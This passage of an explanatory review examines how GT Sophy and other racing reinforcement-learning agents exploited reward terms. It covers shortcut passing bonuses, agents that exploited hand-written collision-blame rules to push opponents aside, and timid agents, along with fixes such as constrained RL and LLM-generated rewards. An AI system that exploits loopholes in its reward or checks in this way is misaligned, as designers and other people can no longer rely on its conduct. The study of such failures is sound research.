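Checking the window at both decisions also matters. Lee and colleagues, who used the same window for their camera-based agent, publish a formula that checks only the current gap. Under that formula, a car that drops from 39.5 to 40.5 metres behind an opponent gets no penalty, but it earns a bonus for the metre it regains when it returns. This is technically a positive cycle, but at their weight each round trip earns only 3 points, and they don't report any agent exploiting it.

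Discounting weakens the symmetry. If an agent gains 20 metres on an opponent and loses them five seconds later, the loss subtracts only about 12 points, so the agent still nets about 8. This favours early passes, even ones that won't last. Wurman and colleagues observed that GT Sophy took the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent enough road to use the slipstream and pass back.

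In Nature's peer review file, the referee J. Christian Gerdes, who works on full-size autonomous race cars, linked similar behaviour to the reward. He noticed that three GT Sophy cars fell back from the field while running close together in the July race at Seaside. He wrote that an experienced driver would often follow for a while, because attacking and defending slow both cars, but that the passing reward was too short-term to teach this. The researchers agreed that GT Sophy had tactics but little strategy. Gerdes inferred the cause from a race plot and video, without testing the bonus.

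The benefit of the passing bonus is better documented. In an ablation, Wurman and colleagues raced teams of four agents against four copies of a slightly weaker GT Sophy. The eight finishing positions are worth 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so a team needs more than 19.5 of the 39 points to win. The standard agents averaged 19.73 points, while those trained without the passing bonus averaged 14.88, the largest drop of any change tested in that comparison. Removing the special practice at slipstream passing, for instance, reduced the score only to 18.57.

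### A new reason to cut corners

The passing bonus depends on centreline distance, so a car can earn it by taking a shortcut. Masking the progress reward when the car is off course doesn't prevent this, because the passing formula has no condition about where the tyres are.

In the invented chicane used earlier, the legal line and the shortcut both earned 120 points over four seconds once progress was masked. If three opponents are 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead on the legal line, and a car takes the shortcut, passes all three and leaves them more than 20 metres behind, it gains 30, 40 and 50 metres on them within the window. At a weight of 1, that adds 120 points and doubles its total. To deter the shortcut, the off-course penalty has to outweigh this gain, which increases with the number of cars nearby.

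Wurman and colleagues therefore masked the passing bonus in the first and final chicanes at Sarthe to "strongly discourage the agent from cutting corners to gain a passing reward". They had already doubled the off-course penalty there. The mask applies whether or not the car is off course, so the agent earns no bonus for a clean pass in those chicanes either.

The mask also removes the loss for dropping back. An agent that gives up 15 metres in the chicane and regains them on the next straight earns a net bonus, while one that gains 15 metres in the chicane and loses them on the straight takes a net loss. The mask therefore slightly favours waiting in the chicane and attacking afterwards, which is sensible racing at Sarthe. However, it also lets an agent earn a small net reward by repeatedly losing and regaining the same distance, which the symmetric formula had prevented.

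The mask didn't stop the behaviour completely. In their reply to Gerdes, the researchers wrote that GT Sophy still attempted passes in the final chicane, which they had "tried very much to discourage", and received a penalty when it could have waited to pass later in the race. A slow car ahead delays the agent's exit from the chicane, and the progress reward still favours getting out sooner.

### What the agent can't see about a collision

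The passing bonus also makes riskier moves worthwhile. In the opening example, a pass from 10 metres behind to 10 metres ahead adds 20 points at a weight of 1. A failed attempt loses another 30 points, as the opponent pulls out of the window. The break-even chance of a collision rises from 2.4% to about 10%. A collision also doesn't always stop the agent, which may lose little by pushing the opponent wide and still earn the full bonus.

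Racing rules forbid such pushes, but according to Wurman and colleagues, a small amount of accidental contact is common and acceptable, and the conditions for a penalty are ambiguous. Stewards consider the context, including how the contact affects the cars immediately afterwards. GT Sophy receives only a flag that contact has occurred. Its designers had to turn a judgement about blame into a number that a program could calculate within a tenth of a second.

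Sony AI's researchers began by penalising every collision. Their *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes early tests against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, in which the agent was sometimes too cautious. It braked near other cars and gave way when they approached, and the researchers worried that human players would learn to exploit this.

An agent that loses points for collisions caused by other drivers becomes cautious, because better driving can avoid only part of the penalty, while keeping away from other cars avoids all of it. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the others to pass and then drove on alone, much like the earlier agent that stood still to avoid touching a wall.

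### Trying to assign blame

The obvious improvement was to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. Sony AI considered training a classifier, a program that would learn to identify the car at fault from labelled examples, but didn't have enough labelled collisions. The researchers instead wrote rules by hand, based on the examples they had and on conversations with stewards.

With every version of the rules, the agent found collisions that didn't count as its fault and used them to move opponents aside without losing reward. Wurman and colleagues report that trying to model blame more accurately led to policies that the stewards and test drivers found much too aggressive.

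Neither account describes the individual rules or their loopholes, but a hypothetical rule shows how a loophole can arise. Suppose the program assigns fault for a collision to whichever car is further back. An agent whose nose is half a metre in front can then steer into the car beside it without being penalised, although a steward would see which car caused the contact. Adding a clause about steering closes that loophole but leaves others, which the agent will learn to exploit if contact gains it enough ground. A rule that assigns fault correctly in 95% of collisions may still produce a bad policy, because the agent's mix of collisions will shift away from the one the designers tested.

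The problem became urgent just over a week before the July 2021 event. In an internal test against Polyphony Digital's drivers, the agents crashed into cars to push them out of the way and blocked those that tried to pass. The feedback was that stewards would disqualify such agents from the real event. In the remaining days, the researchers changed the penalties, trained a new batch of agents and tested them to choose the best.

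### Three penalties added together

The new reward included a small penalty for any contact and larger penalties for contact that was more likely to be the agent's fault. The three values below are given before weighting.

| Penalty | When it applies | Size at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Any-collision | The agent is in contact with another car, whoever caused it | 1, however many cars are involved |
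| Rear-end | The agent is in contact with a car ahead of it | Square of the difference between the two cars' velocities, added up over all such cars |
| Unsporting-collision (Sarthe only) | The agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or has a collision in a bend that an opponent didn't cause by hitting it from behind | 1 |

The any-collision penalty applies to all contact, regardless of who is at fault, so the agent can't exploit a rule for assigning blame. The other two penalties restore some of the distinction between careless driving and bad luck.

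The rear-end penalty targets one of the most common ways for an agent to make an opponent lose control and be penalised by stewards. If speeds are in metres per second, the agent loses 4 points for running into a car at a speed difference of 2, and 100 points at a difference of 10. It therefore loses much less for a light touch in a queue of cars than for failing to brake. "Ahead" means further along the centreline, so the rule also covers a car alongside that is slightly in front, though the penalty is then small because the velocities are usually similar.

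This rule is also only a rough guide to blame. If the car in front brakes unexpectedly, the agent behind loses the reward. But stewards often blame the car behind too, and Wurman and colleagues wanted the agent to leave room for a human who brakes a fraction of a second earlier than it would.

At Sarthe, where high speeds made collisions particularly hard to avoid, the researchers first increased the penalty for any collision. That made the agent very timid, so they added a penalty for unsporting collisions instead.

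Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent racing closely has ten contacts. More careful driving would have prevented four of them, but the agent could have prevented the other six only by staying away from other cars. If the penalty is 100 points per contact, careful driving reduces the total by 400, but the agent still loses 600 for racing closely. If the penalty is 20 points per contact, plus 100 for each of the four that careful driving would have prevented, careful driving reduces the total by 480 and the agent loses only 120 for racing closely. The second reward therefore discourages bad driving slightly more and close racing much less.

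This approach works only if the extra penalty applies to roughly the right collisions. In a bend, the agent is exempt from the unsporting rule only when an opponent has hit it from behind, so it still loses reward if it collides with an opponent that turns across its path. But if the rule misses a deliberate push, the agent still receives the smaller penalty.

### Too aggressive and too timid

A week of changes to the penalties altered the agents' behaviour considerably. In their reply to the referees, the researchers describe the July race version as timid around other cars. At Sarthe it once slowed down and moved over to let Tomoaki Yamanaka, one of the human drivers, pass. It also failed to use its speed when a car was 50 to 70 metres ahead, a distance at which the passing bonus doesn't apply, and it lost places at the start.

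Takuma Miyazono, one of the drivers, remembered the same event differently. He told MIT Technology Review, in *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*, that GT Sophy went into corners so aggressively that it pushed human drivers off the track a few times. After the October rematch, he said it left just enough room for a second car in a corner. The article gives penalties as a key reason for the July defeat, while the researchers' reply focuses on timidity, catching up and poor starts.

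A single policy can fit both descriptions. An agent may brake too readily beside a car on a straight and still arrive too fast at a corner that a human takes more slowly. No single penalty weight would fix both faults, because raising it worsens the first and lowering it worsens the second.

For October, the researchers changed the practice scenarios, enlarged the network, improved the training opponents and made small changes to the rewards. They also tested the agent against top drivers every week or two. Because they made these changes together, the agent's better driving conduct in October isn't evidence that any one of them was responsible.

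According to Sony AI, the any-collision penalty no longer made the agent timid, as it had early on, because the agent had become better at driving near other cars and could race closely with fewer contacts. It also practised against better-behaved opponents and had better information about them. One early method of detecting opponents measured the distance to other cars along up to two dozen rays, which left blind spots between the rays and didn't show how fast a car was moving. A second method divided the area around the agent into cells, but a small movement could put an opponent into a different cell and abruptly change the network's output. The final method listed each nearby car in order, with its position, velocity and acceleration.

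Sony AI illustrates the result with the critic's estimates from a moment in the October event when GT Sophy was beside an opponent on a straight. When the car is moved closer to the opponent, the estimates still favour driving straight ahead but fall sharply for steering into the opponent. The penalties were meant to teach this distinction, although one chosen moment can't show how consistently the agent had learned it.

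The start at Sarthe needed a separate compromise. Eight cars accelerated from a standstill into the first chicane, and the crowd was less orderly with human drivers in it than with eight copies of GT Sophy. The researchers tried many variations of the reward to find a policy that test drivers accepted and didn't give up too many places. In the October race, they used one such policy for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

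### What happened without the penalties

In an ablation at Sarthe, Wurman and colleagues trained one version of the agent without the any-collision penalty and another with no collision penalties at all, then raced them in teams of four against four copies of the October GT Sophy. Their chart plots team score against the number of "questionable collisions", which they call a rough indication of possible penalties. Each point is the average of ten seven-lap races.

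As Wurman and colleagues removed the penalties, the agents became notably more aggressive. Test drivers and stewards judged both versions much too unsportsmanlike. The researchers plot the scores and collision counts but don't print the values.

The first version is more informative than the second because it kept the penalties for rear-ending and unsporting collisions, which cover most of what a steward would object to, and the judges still rejected it. This supports the claim that a penalty for every contact was needed to close the loopholes. No experiment removed either of those two penalties separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

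A second ablation at Sarthe changed the opponents instead of the reward. GT Sophy was unprepared for human imprecision, especially early braking, when it had trained only against copies of itself. Wurman and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't arise in chess or Go, where a player's mistake can't earn the opponent a penalty. They therefore trained GT Sophy against a mixture of the game's built-in drivers and well-behaved agents from earlier experiments.

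To test the mixture, they trained five agents from scratch against each of three sets of opponents. They again raced teams of four against the October GT Sophy, and each data point comes from ten seven-lap races.

| Opponents in training | Team score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents | Best of the three | Fewest |
| Built-in drivers only | Middling | Many |
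| Agents prone to causing accidents | Not very competitive | Agents tended to avoid opponents |

The built-in drivers behaved too uniformly for the agent to learn how to deal with other opponents. Against accident-prone opponents, the agents seemed to learn that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away. Sony AI calls this a kind of "learned helplessness". The collision penalties were the same for all three groups, so the same penalties can produce an aggressive or a timid agent, depending on the opponents it trains against.

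Removing penalties probably increased collisions more than changing the opponents did, since the vertical axis of the first chart runs to 120 questionable collisions and that of the second only to 50. However, the count is an automatic estimate. The researchers told the referees that such measures were only "directionally indicative" of good sportsmanship, and they relied on people for the final judgement.

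### The same terms in a later agent

For their camera-based agent, Lee and colleagues reused the passing bonus, at 3 points a metre, alongside two contact penalties. One applied to any contact, with a weight of 6, and the other grew with the square of the speed difference between the cars, with a weight of 0.5. Their description doesn't limit the speed-based penalty to hitting a car ahead, and it includes no unsporting-collision penalty, even at Sarthe.

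If speed is in metres per second, these weights give the distance the agent must gain on one opponent to offset the penalty for one decision step in contact.

| Speed difference | Penalty | Ground gained that offsets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 m |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 18.5 | 6.2 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 56 | 18.7 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 206 | 68.7 m |

The penalty for a heavy impact is larger than any bonus the agent can earn by passing one car, because the bonus window is only 60 metres long. But a gentle push that gains the agent 10 metres earns 30 points, which is more than the penalty for touching a car that is moving 5 metres per second slower. Under the reward alone, some contact therefore still gains the agent points overall, particularly where a single push gains ground on several cars.

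Lee and colleagues dealt with part of this when they chose the final policies. In each of three training runs, they considered only the policies that spent less time in contact with other cars than a human champion had in his worst attempt, and took the one with the largest winning margin. They then ran 500 races with each chosen policy, and at Sarthe the agent still spent more time in contact than the champion did. They attribute this to the game's randomness, which scatters the cars before the first corner, where most of the collisions occurred. A version of GT Sophy that received the other cars' exact positions had less contact there, so knowing where they were probably helped as well.

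In these tests, the agent raced only against built-in drivers, the same kind it had trained against, so the results don't show whether it would race politely against people or any other kind of opponent. In Wurman and colleagues' ablation, agents trained only against built-in drivers caused many collisions when they raced copies of GT Sophy.

### Doing without an overtaking reward

In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, by contrast, Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent without a reward for overtaking. The agent was built for F1TENTH, a competition for robot cars about a tenth of the size of a real racing car. Their first agents did receive a reward for overtaking, but they drove poorly when no opponent was directly in front of them, so the researchers removed it.

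They describe the problem as reward hacking, another term for exploiting a reward, but the evidence for that is weak. They don't give the abandoned reward's formula or any results for it, and driving badly on an empty track doesn't show that the agent earned more reward by doing so. It may have had too little practice alone, or learned to steer by the car in front. The study they cite at this point is about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fitted its training but fails elsewhere, and that may be the better description.

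Their final reward treats other cars as obstacles. The agent earns reward for progress along the track, reduced by up to 70% when it comes within about half a metre of a wall or another car. A collision subtracts 25 points and ends the episode. Unlike GT Sophy's contact penalties, the reduction begins before the cars touch, which warns the agent before a collision. It also discourages close racing, regardless of which car is at fault.

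The agent learned to overtake. In simulation it succeeded in 88% of 300 attempts, against 55% for an agent trained without other cars. On real cars the figures were 87% and 56%. Neither agent had the overtaking reward, so this comparison measures the value of practising with opponents, not the effect of that reward.

The result doesn't conflict with GT Sophy needing a passing bonus, because Steiner and colleagues gave their agent a much higher top speed than its opponents. In training, the agent could reach 2 metres per second and its opponents 1.5, so staying behind another car would reduce its possible progress by a quarter, compared with 1% in the example at the start. In the tests on real cars, the opponent's top speed was half the agent's.

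## Can anything replace hand-tuned penalties?

Leaving the road is worthwhile whenever it gains more reward than the penalty removes, and that gain depends on the car and the track. In the invented chicane used earlier, the shortcut takes 1.6 seconds on the grass, with progress masked. A car that continues at 180 km/h gains nothing by cutting, so a penalty of 25 points per second off course, or 40 points in all, easily keeps it on the road. A car that can continue at 300 km/h gains 80 points from the same shortcut, so the penalty would have to exceed 50 points per second to deter it.

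Setting every weight high enough for the worst case is risky because large penalties destabilised GT Sophy's critic and made other agents stand still. Weights also affect each other. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a simple navigation game. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent per combination.

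With the marker rule alone, every weight tested produced an agent that obeyed it. With the marker and lava rules together, only 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both and still did well at reaching the goal. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. The grid was coarse, so the search may have missed a good setting, but good settings clearly became rarer as rules were added. GT Sophy's current reward has eight terms, and the same search over the weights that balance the other seven against progress would take 823,543 training runs of about ten days each.

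*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) describes a similar problem in CarRacing, where an agent had to drive smoothly and stay near the middle of the lane. A version with fixed penalty weights scored well on the main task but did not meet the required standard for smoothness or lane position, and small changes in the weights altered the result.

### A language model that writes the reward

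Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, gave the job of choosing terms and weights to a language model. Their task description was "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The system then worked in rounds:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposes reward terms in English, writes them as Python code and gives each a weight. It receives the names, types and comments of the variables that the game reports, but not the game's own code. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again.
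2. The model produces ten such rewards. A filter checks how often each one ranks pairs of earlier drives in the same order as the system's judge did, and keeps the best five.
3. A separate agent trains on each of the five rewards for 300 epochs, a fifth of the usual length.
4. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares the five agents in pairs, using game data and video of the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter. A statistical model turns the ten comparisons into a ranking.
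5. One of the researchers watches the winner and writes comments. GPT-4o receives these with the winning code and a record of what each term contributed during training, and revises the reward.

After four rounds, the researchers trained agents on the final reward for the full 1,500 epochs. The 20 short training runs before that took as much training as four complete GT Sophy agents.

People still did a good deal of the work. The researchers tidied the variable names and comments, told the model what counted as out of bounds, and wrote feedback after each round. They also took the learning algorithm and most of its settings from GT Sophy, including the discount factor.

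The researchers tested the agents in Gran Turismo 7 with one car on Lake Maggiore, in four-lap races against 19 built-in drivers, starting from last place. An agent that spent too long off course or in contact with other cars counted as finishing last. The limits for both were the highest values among five GT Sophy agents, so GT Sophy could not exceed them, a bias in its favour that the researchers acknowledge. They ran the full system ten times, along with a version that tried one reward per round and a version in which a language model replaced the human feedback.

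| Measure | Full system | One reward per round | No human feedback | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agents within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Average distance to the leading car, best agent | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

The human expert had played the series for over 25 years and regularly ranked in the top 5% of players. The full system therefore produced strong and reasonably clean agents every time, but beat GT Sophy in only three runs out of ten. The distances somewhat overstate its typical performance, because each is the best result from ten separately designed rewards. All the results come from one car and one track, so they don't show how well a generated reward would transfer to other cars or tracks.

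Ma and colleagues saw some agents exploit their rewards by taking illegal shortcuts, so they added time off course to the evaluation. They don't report how many agents did this or under which rewards. They do report that seven of the ten final agents produced without human feedback broke at least one limit, but their count doesn't separate time off course from contact.

All 200 rewards the researchers analysed from the full system contained a penalty for leaving the track. If any agent that took shortcuts was trained with one of these rewards, its penalty was too weak or covered the wrong cases.

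### Did the model rediscover GT Sophy's reward?

The generated terms fell into the same broad categories as GT Sophy's hand-made ones. Every reward included terms for forward progress, track limits and collisions, and 91% included one for smooth driving. About 59% rewarded clean overtaking, and a similar share rewarded gaining places. Only 3.5% penalised overtaking off the track, the problem that led GT Sophy's designers to mask the passing bonus in two chicanes at Sarthe. Wall contact was not one of the ten most common categories, though some collision terms may cover it.

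This agreement suggests that the categories suit the task, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4o discovered them independently. Sony AI had published GT Sophy's reward in 2022, so GPT-4o may have learned about it from its training text. The researchers also supplied variables that contained clues about what to reward.

Although the generated rewards had similar categories to GT Sophy's reward, they still differed clearly from it after Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights to match it as closely as possible. More than half of them encouraged the car to stay near the centreline, which GT Sophy's reward doesn't do. How similar a reward was to GT Sophy's had little to do with how well the agent raced.

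The generated rewards differed mainly in their weights. With suitable weights, almost all of them could closely match the best one. The researchers adjusted the weights of two weak rewards and retrained the agents. One agent improved, while the other finished higher but collided more. So the language model chose the weights, but not reliably.

Its judge was fairly good at telling the agents apart. It agreed with human experts on 74% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 79%. When the judge had video without the game data, its agreement with the experts fell to 63%. The filter in step 2 probably helped little, because it needed about 100 earlier comparisons to be useful and each run collected at most 40.

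A system like this can correct any exploit that the judge or the researcher notices, including back-and-forth driving and obvious shortcuts. It can miss behaviour that first appears after the judge's three minutes of video, or contact too slight to notice.

### A limit on violations instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state how much rule-breaking is acceptable, and training works out the price. For corner-cutting, the problem is to

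maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected progress reward, J_C(π) is the share of decisions it spends off course, and d is the permitted share. The usual method combines these into one quantity,

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the multiplier, plays the part of a penalty weight. The agent learns to maximise this quantity while the program keeps adjusting λ:

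new λ = max(0, old λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The small number η sets the size of each adjustment. If the limit is 1% and the agent is off course for 5% of its decisions, λ rises by 0.04η at each update. Once the agent is off course for less than 1% of its decisions, λ starts to fall. In the chicane example, the penalty would rise past 50 points per second for the faster car and could stay close to zero for the slower one, without anyone calculating either figure.

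*CRLLK* (Easwaran, 2025) and *MetaDrive* (2021) study driving, but not racing. *CRLLK* applies the method to keeping a car in its lane, where designers usually search extensively for weights for each scenario. In *MetaDrive*, a driving simulator, a fixed penalty led to higher reward but many safety violations, while an adjustable multiplier with the same underlying learning method reduced violations for a small loss of reward.

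Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, trained agents on a simulated Formula E circuit in Berlin. They counted violations of stability limits on yaw rate (how fast the car rotates) and sideslip (the angle between where it points and where it is moving), and adjusted the counts for lap time.

| Method on the Berlin track | Lap time | Yaw-rate violations | Sideslip violations |
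|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no limits | 63.6 s | 18.7 | 9.0 |
| Soft actor-critic with multipliers | 104.6 s | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Their full method, TraD-RL | 53.9 s | 17.4 | 5.1 |

The agent in the middle row obeyed the limits best but took nearly twice as long per lap as TraD-RL. Both use multipliers, but TraD-RL adds a precomputed racing line and a second training stage that encourages higher speed, so the table can't show how much the multipliers contributed to TraD-RL's results.

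On Modena, a second track where the agents had not trained, the slower agent lost most of its advantage, with 16.5 yaw-rate violations against 17.1 for TraD-RL. A penalty that suits the training track doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey the limit on other tracks.

Leng and colleagues left track limits in the ordinary reward instead of making them a constraint, with a hand-set weight of 0.2 compared with 0.6 for high speed. The study therefore shows what multipliers can do for a race car's stability, but doesn't test them against corner-cutting.

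### How an agent can spend its allowance

A limit on average time off course could stop an agent from cutting every chicane, but it would still allow some cutting. With a limit of 1 per cent, the agent could spend 1.14 seconds of a 114-second lap off course, enough to cross 57 metres of grass at 180 km/h. It would do best to use this on the shortcut that saves the most time, so it would break track limits on every lap while satisfying the constraint.

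Setting the limit to zero removes the allowance, but then the multiplier can rise and never fall, because the measured share off course can't be below zero. When Roy and colleagues gave their agent a rule it could not obey, never to touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing until the critic's errors grew very large and performance collapsed. They fixed this by scaling the multipliers and the weight on the main reward so that their sum was always one.

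Even achievable limits can keep an agent from completing its task. When Roy and colleagues imposed five limits at once, the agent met them all but failed to reach its goal, much as a racing agent might avoid walls by staying parked. Their agent succeeded after they added a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. A racing designer could similarly require the agent to complete laps within a set time.

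The limit may also need tuning. For a CarRacing test, *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) sets limits on braking and on distance from the lane centre based on an earlier agent's behaviour. Track limits have an advantage because the rule book already defines them.

Constraints can cover wall contact in the same way, with a limit on time against the barrier. Neither limit would prevent back-and-forth driving, because a car can do that without leaving the road or touching a wall. The designer would still have to change the progress reward so that driving back and forth earns no net reward.

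### Checking helper rewards against the real task

Progress rewards and penalties are both helper rewards, which designers add because the real aim, a fast legal lap, gives too little feedback. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, try to keep the help without letting it displace the aim. They presented the method at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 and reissued the paper in July 2025. Their objective is to

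maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

J is the score on the real task, H is the total helper reward, and π_H is a second policy that learns from the helper reward alone. The main policy must do at least as well as π_H on the real task. To enforce this, the program multiplies the real reward by 1 + α, raising α when the main policy does worse than π_H on the real task and lowering it when the main policy does better. Each policy collects half of the training data, and both learn from all of it.

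This safeguard differs from potential-based shaping, which preserves the best possible policy but doesn't ensure that training will find it. In tests by Lee, Hong and Agrawal, methods guaranteed to preserve the best policy often did worse than training on the helper reward alone. Their method improved results on simulated robot tasks and worked better with rewards written by non-experts, but they didn't test it on racing.

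For a race car, the result would depend on how the designer defines the real task. If J measures lap time without checking track limits, and the helper-trained policy cuts corners, the constraint requires the main policy to match the time of an illegal lap. If J counts only legal laps, and the helper-trained policy drives back and forth without finishing any, every policy meets the constraint, including one that also drives back and forth. The real reward still favours completing laps, but the constraint has no effect until the helper-trained policy completes some.

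### Enforcement by the simulator

The simulator can also enforce the rules directly, by cancelling a lap, slowing the car down, ending the episode or taking over the controls.

Cancelling an illegal lap removes any benefit from the shortcut, however much time it saved, but the training signal comes late. With GT Sophy's discount factor, a loss one minute away counts for about 0.2% of its value, so it would have to be roughly 500 times as large as an immediate penalty to have the same effect. Once an agent rewarded only for legal laps has broken the limits, further violations on that lap also lose it no reward, so it may keep cutting corners until the next lap begins.

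Ma and colleagues avoided the delay by disqualifying agents only in the final evaluation. This keeps an illegal result from counting as a success, but the agent can't learn from the disqualification.

A slow-down imposed by the game makes the car lose time, so it needs no separate penalty weight. If the game limits the faster car in the chicane example to 100 km/h for three seconds when it would otherwise be doing 300, the car loses about 167 metres, twice what the shortcut gained. If the slow-down came thirty seconds later, in a Gran Turismo penalty zone, discounting would reduce that loss to about 7 points, and the shortcut would again be worth taking. Even an immediate slow-down has to make the car lose more time than the longest shortcut saves.

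Ending the episode at the first violation can stop both corner-cutting and wall-riding, but it has the same drawbacks as in TORCS.

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) combined this rule with a safety controller in Learn-to-Race, a simulator with tracks modelled on real circuits. A safety critic estimates how close the car will get to the road's edge, even if it drives carefully from then on. If the estimated distance falls below a set margin, the controller takes over before the car leaves the road. The critic doesn't add progress to its estimate, so no amount of progress can outweigh a low one.

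The safety controller based on a simple model of the car helped at first. Early in training, agents using it completed close to 80% of a lap, compared with slightly more than 5% without it, but it braked so readily that they averaged less than 10 km/h. As the agents learned to drive faster, the controller's hard braking and steering could spin the car, and they completed less of the lap than before. A safety controller that learned from experience recovered more smoothly, though Chen and colleagues note that its estimates carry no guarantee.

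*Residual-MPPI* (2024) describes a way to correct an agent after training. GT Sophy can stay stable on the game's grass, which lets it choose overly aggressive routes. A planner adjusts its actions during the drive to keep it on course. The planner doesn't need access to the original reward or critic, but it still needs a definition of the course.

All of these methods enforce the track limit as drawn, even if it is drawn badly. If the limit includes a strip of grass inside a bend, a car can cut across it without triggering a penalty, raising a multiplier or losing its lap. If the limit is too narrow, the agent can't use some of the legal road. *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality* (2020) describes a limit deliberately set inside the real track because the edges are solid walls and touching one can wreck the car.

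The definition of off-course can also change between versions of an agent. GT Sophy's original penalty started when a third tyre went out of bounds, while the version Ma and colleagues used for comparison starts when any tyre leaves the course.

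## What did the agents still do in races and in the released game?

In training, GT Sophy lost reward according to formulas its designers wrote. In races against people, the game and human stewards determined what counted as an offence, and GT Sophy faced drivers it had never trained against.

### Two race days in 2021

Gran Turismo's *Race Together*, the official page for the two events, lists the same three races for both: four laps of Dragon Trail Seaside, six of Lago Maggiore and seven of the Circuit de la Sarthe. Four GT Sophy cars raced against four top Japanese players, and the Sarthe race counted double. The teams' best qualifying times determined which team started from the odd grid positions and which from the even ones.

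According to Gran Turismo's project timeline, GT Sophy set the fastest lap in all three races on 2 July and won two of them. The human team still won the event, 86 points to 70. Sony AI says the last race, at Sarthe, exposed serious weaknesses in how the agents handled several cars at high speed.

The rematch took place 111 days later, on 21 October, with the same tracks, cars and players.

| Race | GT Sophy's finishing places | GT Sophy's points | Human players' points |
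|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Maggiore | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Sarthe (double points) | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 50 | 28 |
| Total | | 104 | 52 |

GT Sophy's team started from the odd-numbered positions, including first. If every car had kept its starting position, the team would have won by 88 points to 68, so a good part of the winning margin came from qualifying. The researchers told Nature's referees that a single race isn't statistically significant, but that in their own tests the October agents consistently beat the July ones.

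### The penalties at Sarthe

Sarthe had the most incidents in October. Wurman and colleagues report that GT Sophy received two penalties there for excessive contact, while the human players received one penalty and two warnings. Both teams also received several smaller penalties for exceeding track limits, particularly in the final chicanes.

These numbers are too small to show which team drove more cleanly. If each of the three larger penalties had been equally likely to go to either team, there would have been a 75% chance of a two-to-one split. Counting the warnings as well reverses the order, since the humans then have three incidents and GT Sophy has two. Wurman and colleagues give no comparable count for July, so the penalties can't show whether the agent's conduct improved between the events.

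The track-limit penalties are even harder to interpret, because the only published count is "several." No race report appears to give a number for each car, but full footage of both events is public, so a viewer could count the penalties.

GT Sophy was still penalized for breaking track limits in the final chicane, despite the special measures its designers had taken there. The human players were too, which suggests that any fast driver is tempted to break the limits there.

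The start also went wrong, even though GT Sophy used a special policy for the first 2,100 metres. In the first chicane, the GT Sophy car in first place collided with a human driver, slid off the course and fell to last. It then overtook the whole field and won. Wurman and colleagues don't say who was at fault for the collision.

That recovery shows why the score is a poor measure of conduct. In the July time trials, GT Sophy's lap at Sarthe was 1.8 seconds faster than Igor Fraga's, which would add up to almost 13 seconds over seven laps. The October agent was slightly slower than the one built for time trials, but a car with an advantage close to that can crash or serve a penalty and still win.

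Immediately after the official race, the same drivers raced at Sarthe again, and GT Sophy used its starting policy for the whole race. The results were similar, so there is no sign that the team needed to switch to a more competitive policy, though this was only one race.

Some contact may have come from the information GT Sophy received about other cars. Each opponent's position was given to it as a single point, whereas a human player sees the whole car. It also had a perfect view behind and to the side, as did every opponent in its training. Wurman and colleagues note that it therefore never learned to take advantage of human blind spots. For the same reason, it had no practice with drivers who fail to notice a car beside them, so it may have driven as if people would leave room even when they hadn't seen it.

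GT Sophy also tried aggressively to pass cars that would soon have to slow down for a penalty, whereas a human driver might wait and pass them easily in the penalty zone. The published list of what the agent observes about opponents doesn't include their penalties, so the agent probably couldn't tell that waiting would help.

### How much of a lap did GT Sophy spend off course?

*Residual-MPPI* gives the most detailed figures. Its researchers, from two American universities and Sony, wanted to change the original GT Sophy's driving so that it stayed on course in Gran Turismo Sport.

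Their planner starts with the actions that GT Sophy would take over the next few moments. It generates many slightly different versions, uses a learned model of the car to predict where each would lead, and adds up a score for every step:

penalty for leaving the course + ω′ × log(probability that GT Sophy would choose the action)

The second term keeps the car close to GT Sophy's own driving, and the weight ω′ sets how strongly. The planner then averages the versions, giving the best-scoring ones the most influence. When the researchers removed the second term, the car left the track at the first corner and never completed a lap.

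They compared the planner with a new agent that learned the same task by reinforcement learning. *Residual-MPPI* gives these averages over 30 laps.

| Driver | Lap time | Off-course steps | Laps of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy, unchanged | 117.77 s | 93.1 | – |
| GT Sophy with the planner | 123.34 s | 9.0 | About 2,000 |
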